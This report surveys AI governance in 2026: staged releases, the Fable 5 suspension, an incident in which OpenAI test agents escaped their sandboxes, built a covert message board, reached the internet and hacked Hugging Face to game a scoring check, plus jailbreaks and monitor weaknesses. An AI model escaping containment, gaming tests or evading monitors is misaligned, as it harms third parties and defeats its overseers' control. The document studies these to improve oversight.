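Each stage gives the developer evidence that the previous one could not, mostly because more people try more things. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 task out of 100,000. Partners who run 10,000 tasks in total have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the public then runs 10 million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Early stages are good for finding common faults, but rare ones tend to appear only once many people are using the model.

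A model also gets harder to withdraw as more people gain access to it. A developer can easily cut off fifty partners. It can still switch off a model it hosts for millions of customers, though many will rely on the model by then. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot withdraw the model at all. The developer therefore learns most from the steps that are hardest to reverse, which is a good reason to take them slowly.

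OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. When it announced the model in February 2019, it held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It published larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued more broadly that gradual release lets people and institutions get used to AI and work out rules while the stakes are still fairly low. This argument is convenient for a company that earns money from releases, and it assumes that each model is only somewhat stronger than the one before.

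### Claude Mythos Preview

Restricted access can also give defenders a head start over attackers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws. According to Tarre's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (2026), the launch group included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* also names Google, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase in the launch group.

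By early June, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is the company's own figure, and it counts flaws found rather than fixed. Anthropic acknowledges that the slow part is now verifying the flaws, reporting them and getting corrected software to users. Until users have the corrected software, a list of known flaws would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

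Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so the choice of partners makes sense. But the programme included only about 200 organisations, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools.

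### One model with two sets of safeguards

In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release hacking abilities like these to the public. On 9 June it released a newer model, Claude Fable 5, for general use, but blocked most security work. Claude Mythos 5, launched the same day, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

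The main difference is in the classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block clearly harmful requests and also ambiguous ones, such as a request to look for vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. They also block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so a user who tricks them will often get help only with a request in that margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate people with legitimate work.

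With two versions, defenders can work with the model's most dangerous part while the public uses the rest. Anthropic can also keep the hacking abilities restricted for as long as it likes, instead of delaying the whole release by a few months. But this approach relies heavily on the classifiers, because anyone who fully defeated them would have something close to Mythos 5.

Fable 5 also restricted work on developing frontier language models, and at first users could not see these limits. After criticism, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. Hidden safeguards are harder to get around, but they undermine one purpose of a staged release, because outside researchers cannot learn much about a model if they don't know when its safeguards are limiting it.

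### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive American technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it cut off all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

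The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model worldwide in under five hours.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order removed access to an ability that people could still get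 from other models.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details that could counter it. There is also a case for acting before anyone proves serious harm, since Anthropic thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost every new release in the industry.

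The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government early access to test important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing cooperation and new offers, so it is unclear which, if any, the government demanded.

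Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June, although the companies drafting it sell or distribute the models whose jailbreaks it would rate.

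### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's staged release that autumn was much shorter. On 30 September, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced Gemini 4 Argon as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). He wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach" (quoted in BOL News, *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). Vetted defenders had access first, through a scheme that Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes as a head start for bodies such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release and adjusting its guardrails based on testers' feedback, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

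On 13 October, 13 days later, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that free users still had to wait. That was enough time to find obvious faults in the model's safeguards, but hardly enough for a hospital to repair its software. Google also planned to give hundreds more vetted defenders a version without the cyber guardrails, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Defenders would therefore keep some advantage after the general release, provided the guardrails on the public version hold.

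CNA describes Google as trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. Google has not published a standard that Argon had to meet before the wider release, so outsiders cannot tell how much the date depended on safety evidence and how much on competition.

### The adaptation buffer

The head start ends when attackers can get the same ability from someone else. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why this happens even if nobody steals or leaks a model. As training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance takes less computing power (which they call the access effect), and a fixed budget buys higher performance (the performance effect). The developer with the most computing power therefore reaches a dangerous capability first. Developers with smaller budgets reach it later, by which time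 the leader has moved further ahead.

The length of the delay depends on developers' budgets and on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer with a third of the leader's budget could match a capability after one year, and a developer with a ninth of the budget could match it after two. Followers can catch up sooner if they increase their spending or learn from the leader's methods.

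*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that restricting what models can do is not enough, and that society must also adapt to them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She values this period because people already know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests, for example, helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

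Toner argues that permanently keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation would require ever more intrusive controls, because the ability keeps getting cheaper. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She does support modest delays, which give defenders more time to prepare. Better forecasting also gives them more time, since they can start before the capability appears.

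Anyone can run open-weight models and remove their safeguards, so how far these models lag behind closed ones is a rough measure of the buffer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the general lag at about 4 months in May 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had estimated 4 to 8 months in December 2025 and noted that the gap had narrowed over two years. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An AISI official had estimated 5 to 7 months in June 2026, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

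Suppose defenders need 3 months with a model to repair the flaws it can find. If they get access immediately, a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves them 1 to 4 months to spare. Any delay in access reduces that margin by the same amount. The second group of Glasswing partners joined 8 weeks (about 2 months) after the first, so they would finish between 1 month late and 2 months early. An organisation that waits more than 4 months for access could not finish in time even with a lag of 7 months.

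These figures are rough. The 3 months is an assumption, and old equipment in a power station may take far longer to repair. Test scores may not reflect how useful a model is in a real attack, and the next lag may differ from the last. The buffer could also end early if someone steals a model's weights, jailbreaks the public version, or releases a rival model without adequate safeguards. Even so, the calculation suggests that developers should give defenders access as soon as they recognise a dangerous ability, because each week of delay uses up part of a short buffer.

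### Objections to staged release

Staged release favours organisations that are already powerful. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's richest companies, and early access to a strong model is commercially valuable. Anthropic can reply that when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software benefits. This is a good reason to begin with them, but a small water company still needs people to install the fixes and to check the software that only it uses. Access can also depend on nationality. Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for its foreign partners.

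Vetting can fail too, and the risk grows with the number of partners. If each partner has an independent 0.5% chance per year of giving the wrong person access, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. Such a failure need not be disastrous while the developer hosts the model, because the intruder gets an account that the developer can close, not the model's weights. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, but this kind of monitoring limits the damage only if the developer notices the misuse in time.

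Another objection is that rivals will not wait. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and said they might release them without safeguards against misuse. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that cheap open models leave defenders less time to prepare. One developer's restraint cannot stop a capability from spreading, but it gives defenders time to prepare until the next developer catches up. Competition may still shorten the restricted stage. Mythos Preview had been with its partners for nine weeks when Fable 5 came out, Google's restricted stage for Argon lasted 13 days, and OpenAI planned only days between releasing GPT-6 Astra to the first organisations and to paying customers.

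An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues against any reliance on restricted access. It calls the approach brittle because everything depends on a single chokepoint, and recommends spreading defences across society instead. This is a sound criticism of permanent restriction, but a short restriction is easier to justify, provided people use the time to build those defences.

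Staged release protects less well against loss of control than against misuse. Toner says her argument does not cover loss of control, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Choosing trustworthy users helps prevent misuse, but it helps much less when a model exceeds its instructions, since a model may do that for an honest user too. Gradual access also does not prevent dependence, which can build up at each stage without any misuse.

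Releasing a model in stages helps somewhat, because fewer people run it at first, the developer can limit its tools, and partners can report strange behaviour before millions of others rely on it. Google, for instance, monitors Argon's reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond what the user intended. But a developer's own staff use a model before any partner does, often with wider access to sensitive systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal OpenAI test, so no restriction on customers would have stopped them.

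## Should the rules start before a model is released?

The model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule that takes effect at release would not have applied to it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the company did not give any model that rating until September.

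METR argued in January 2025, in the post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. Three months later, Apollo Research published a fuller argument about what developers do with their models before releasing them.

### The argument about internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more inside the company than as a product. A company that automates its research can build a better model, use it to automate more of the research, and pull further ahead of its rivals. It also has less and less reason to show them what it has.

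An internal model may lack the safeguards of the version customers use, and it may have wider permissions. Staff, and sometimes other AI systems, have privileged access to it and use it for the company's most valuable work, including developing its successor models.

Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could end badly. In the first, a company unknowingly uses a scheming system for AI research, perhaps even in place of its safety researchers. Such a system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. It can then gather resources and influence later models, while the people who might catch it rely on it for their checks. In the second, which could happen even with an obedient model, a company whose AI research speeds itself up could accumulate great power before any government noticed, and then disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

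They recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use and test models for scheming before staff use them. A written policy would set out who may use a model and under what conditions, and two new internal bodies would supervise these decisions. Companies would also share the test results with selected staff and government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with governments. These measures have precedents, since developers of new pesticides, chemicals and biological agents already face limits on access and use inside their own organisations.

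In April 2025 the argument rested on incentives and on forecasts by company leaders. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used their own models internally. They expected companies to cut back on releases, which has not happened so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put new frontier models on sale in 2026. But they were right to suspect that a model might have fewer safeguards inside the company than outside it.

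### The attack on Hugging Face

The problem began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task it could not complete, because the task depended on files that the agent could not reach without internet access. The agent kept working on the task and eventually tried to break out of its test environment. On 12 May another agent with a similar problem left a note in a shared software service, asking whether any other agent had the file it needed. More agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet.

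Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI repaired it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders of the response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another.

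In the test, ExploitGym, agents must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

On 8 July the agents set up a new board and reached the internet again. They guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into the company's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers, reached a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour for OpenAI.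 They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they had read that the test would also check how they found it. They therefore went on attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. METR and Redwood likewise concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. One stopped because it doubted it had permission, then continued after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

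The agents seem to have been pursuing only a good score, so this was not the scheming that Stix and colleagues had described. That makes the case more worrying in one respect, because impossible tasks, persistence and a way to communicate were enough to produce a serious break-in. A developer therefore cannot rule out such a break-in just by showing that its model has no secret long-term goals.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when a security alert led it to agents that were taking over one of its research clusters. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel the exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), that was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. It told the public on 21 July. The break-in came 46 days after the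 agents first accessed the internet in May, and OpenAI's alert came 8 days after the break-in.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a separate 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the training in May and the missed warnings, so the public largely depends on OpenAI to explain why its staff did not act. The investigators spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

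### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's customers had better protection than its own laboratory. The company had switched off some safeguards for the test, as is normal. It was also not running the monitors that check a model's written reasoning, although it used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents. In a later test, the standard ChatGPT set-up made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

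OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company refined its monitors on this same behaviour during the investigation, so the estimate may partly reflect hindsight. Also, the alert of 27 June did reach people, and they let the run continue.

Some of the changes address that human failure. OpenAI has written clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI now also monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation. For models like Astra, it does so whenever they use tools for any purpose. It also quarantined the research model, delayed its largest training runs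 and began to reward agents for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

On 20 September, soon after the new rules were introduced, an agent in training reached a public chatbot. If the alert counted as one of the most severe, OpenAI stopped the run about two hours later than the rules required, but it noticed the escape far sooner than it had noticed the one in July.

### Incidents at other developers

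Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes similar failures at Anthropic, whose Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and then got into the systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April and attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Developers therefore have to check that a test environment is sealed rather than trust its settings. Holz reported that Meta disclosed a similar case, so the problem extends beyond the two companies that advertise their safety work most. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions after July, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

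Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the entire internet. He gives no calculation for this, and he runs a competitor of OpenAI. But his reasoning is sound in one respect, because the attack did little damage partly because the agents' abilities were limited, and agents are becoming more capable.

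### Rules for training and internal use

One proposal is to assess a model's risks when training starts and again before staff begin to use it. The first assessment would be a forecast, but the second could use tests. The second would also cover a prototype like the one in July, which was never close to a release decision.

Outsiders can also assess a company at regular intervals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone was about to release a model. This kind of review can therefore cover models that a company keeps to itself, though participation was voluntary and each company approved what METR could disclose about it. Legal duties on internal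 use are still patchy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, covers internal use only in some cases.

A developer could also write a safety case before a large training run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as part of development. OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case holds only for a given context. In training, that context consists of the computers, tools and tasks the developer gives its agents.

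Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for its training runs in May and June. The company might have argued that agents without internet access could not gain it, that agents on separate tasks could not communicate, that monitors would reveal any failure, and that staff would then stop the run. The note of 12 May contradicted the claim about communication, and by 26 May the claim about internet access was also false. If the safety case had listed these events as reasons to stop the run, the team that saw them in late May would have known to do so.

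But the document might also have given false reassurance, because OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox (the isolated environment where the agents worked) and would surely have cited this as evidence. A safety case for training is therefore most useful as a list of conditions for stopping, provided someone checks them during the run.

Isolated computing is meant to keep one failure from leading to others. In July, one failure did lead to others because many separate runs used the same software service and even the same login credentials. OpenAI has since removed the shared credentials from new research work and is building separate barriers, so that an agent that gets through one cannot automatically reach the internet or other internal networks. The shared service existed because agents often need to install software. Each new barrier makes that harder, which makes research less convenient.

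Isolation also suits tests, such as a hacking test, better than everyday work, because a company cannot seal off an agent from the code it is supposed to improve. When AI systems work on AI research, the developer has to rely more on limited permissions, such as allowing an agent to propose changes to a training run but not to approve them. Stix and colleagues recommend similar limits for people, with several levels of access to internal models according to need.

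### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer follows rules like these unless someone independent is there to check. Amodei therefore proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

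Outside evaluation of AI companies is modeled on bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they affect the public. Anthropic itself makes this comparison, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison flatters Anthropic and OpenAI, though, because they choose their evaluators and banks do not. Large banks also get whole teams of examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

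In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in a few categories defined in advance, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

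Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. These financial ties are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators be financially independent, or with an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such ties. Accenture's findings will therefore deserve more scepticism than METR's.

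OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It consists of pilots with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
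- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

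These are sensible questions, and Apollo Research's come close to the scheming scenario it described in 2025. But the groups have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check was the first task on Amodei's list. It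 also matters because staff decisions made July's technical failures worse, and an evaluator could discover those decisions only by talking to staff or reading their messages.

Over three weeks in July and August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood tested how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. In a similar exercise that METR published in March, a METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

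METR has also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, the misalignment section in October and the automated research section in November. It had already reviewed such reports before it had employee-level access, so it is not yet clear from these reviews how much the new arrangement adds.

### Objections to embedded evaluators

Companies worry that outside evaluations could expose their trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and they fear that an evaluator's staff could take what they learn to a rival. The worry is reasonable. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in August, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the work on site, as OpenAI did in the summer by having evaluators use company devices that never left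 the building.

However, the commercially valuable information that a company keeps secret may also be necessary for judging a risk. Anthropic, for example, does not give METR access to its model architecture. An architecture that let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down would be worth hiding from competitors, but it would also make the model harder to monitor. METR's right to comment on redactions partly addresses this problem, since readers at least learn that something is missing.

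Another complaint is that outside scrutiny slows research. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safeguards have brought significant costs and delays, but it added them after an attack that an earlier check might have prevented. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that models going rogue are themselves a business risk. Some delay is also intended, because an evaluator whose findings could never delay a training run would have little influence on its safety.

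The evaluators' dependence on the companies they evaluate is a harder problem to answer. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams and decides which employees they may speak to. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say this arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have reason to be critical, but OpenAI said it fired them over the sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration, and that may discourage the remaining staff from being candid.

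Apollo Research's main protection is its right to describe the limits of its review. It can tell readers which questions it could not assess and when OpenAI declined to confirm a finding, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a result is unfavourable. This makes it harder for the company to present a narrow review as proof that nothing is wrong. It does not help an evaluator whose host declines to renew a four-month or six-week contract. Bank examiners don't face pressure to win renewal because the regulator sends them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among the five principles Amodei wants written into law.

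## How can a deployed system be watched, corrected and stopped?

An embedded evaluator works at the developer, but many failures will happen in the offices and firms that use the system. Suppose a city housing office buys an AI agent to process applications for rent support. The agent reads each application, checks the applicant's income in a tax database, updates the case file, writes to the applicant and prepares the payment. A developer trained the model, a vendor may have built the product around it, and the office decides which tasks to give the agent.

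In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of five countries published advice for such buyers in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and to consider first whether they could simply drop a repetitive process. Read strictly, this would rule out the housing office's use of an agent, because rent support involves private data and a mistake can make someone lose their home. But the agencies acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, so many users have evidently gone further than this advice allows.

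In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies deploying AI sort each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and how easily people can reverse an error. A housing office using an AI agent, for example, can correct a badly worded letter in a day but may be unable to undo an eviction that follows a missed payment. Xavier also argues that a public body cannot pass its responsibility to a vendor, so the office has to name the people who may overrule the agent. The proposal draws on existing reports and research, and Xavier has not tested it in a real institution.

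### Permissions and approval

The office might let the agent read only the current applicant's tax record, and prepare payments but not release them. The vendor has to build a product that allows such specific permissions. The agencies recommend that access rights expire when a task ends and that the system check them again at every action, because an attacker can exploit an approval granted at start-up and never reviewed.

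Narrow permissions limit the damage whatever the cause, so they are the most dependable measure on the list. But they do not stop an agent from using legitimate access badly. An agent that is allowed to edit case files can put the same error into thousands of them. Someone with few permissions can also get an agent with many permissions to act for them. In the agencies' example, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, even though the insider has no authority over the logs.

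A person should approve any step that is costly or hard to reverse before the agent takes it. The agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which steps these are. The developer or vendor must make the agent wait for a decision, and the office must provide someone with time to make it. If the agent prepares 400 payments a day and one official reviews them all in an eight-hour day, each gets 72 seconds. If only the 40 largest or most unusual need approval, each gets 12 minutes.

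Approval fails when the official sees only what the agent wrote. If the agent misread the applicant's income, its summary will contain the wrong figure and still look consistent. The official needs the original documents and must be able to refuse without falling behind on their work.

### Identifiers, logs and monitoring

An identifier ties each action to a responsible party. The agencies recommend that developers give every agent its own cryptographic identity, which works like a signature that others can verify. The office would keep a register of its agents, and the tax database would reject any agent missing from it. If an agent misbehaves on someone else's system, the system's owner can find out whom to call. An identifier cannot establish that an action was right, and anyone who steals an agent's keys can impersonate it.

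The office also needs logs of what the agent read, which tools it used, what it decided and who changed its permissions. The vendor should build in this logging by default. The office should store the logs where the agent cannot alter them, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies warn that logs become huge and repetitive, and that tools may act outside the part of the system that the logs cover. When several agents share a task, staff may struggle to work out which one caused an error.

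Nobody can read all this as it happens, so the office needs automated monitoring, which is software that compares the agent's behaviour with what it should be doing and raises an alarm or pauses the agent when the two differ. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a week, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff receive about 109 alerts, and one in twelve is real. If the agent improves until only one action a week is harmful, fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Staff may then start to dismiss alerts and miss a serious one.

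Someone also has to act on an alert. In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) complains that monitoring usually produces a report but no decision on whether the system may stay in use. Alsayed works for a firm that sells AI assurance and is mainly concerned with fairness, but the complaint applies here too. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. Xavier proposes deciding the response in advance. For example, the housing office might decide that if the agent opens the file of anyone who has not applied, it loses access to the tax database until a named official restores it. Xavier also wants a review every three or six months, covering near misses, updates to the model and any increase in what the agent does unaided.

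### What suppliers disclose about their agents

Buyers will find little information for comparing products on these points. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that work with considerable autonomy, need no programming skill and either attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. For each agent, they looked for 45 pieces of information in public documents, demonstrations and correspondence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only those behind 4 of the 30 agents sent substantive comments.

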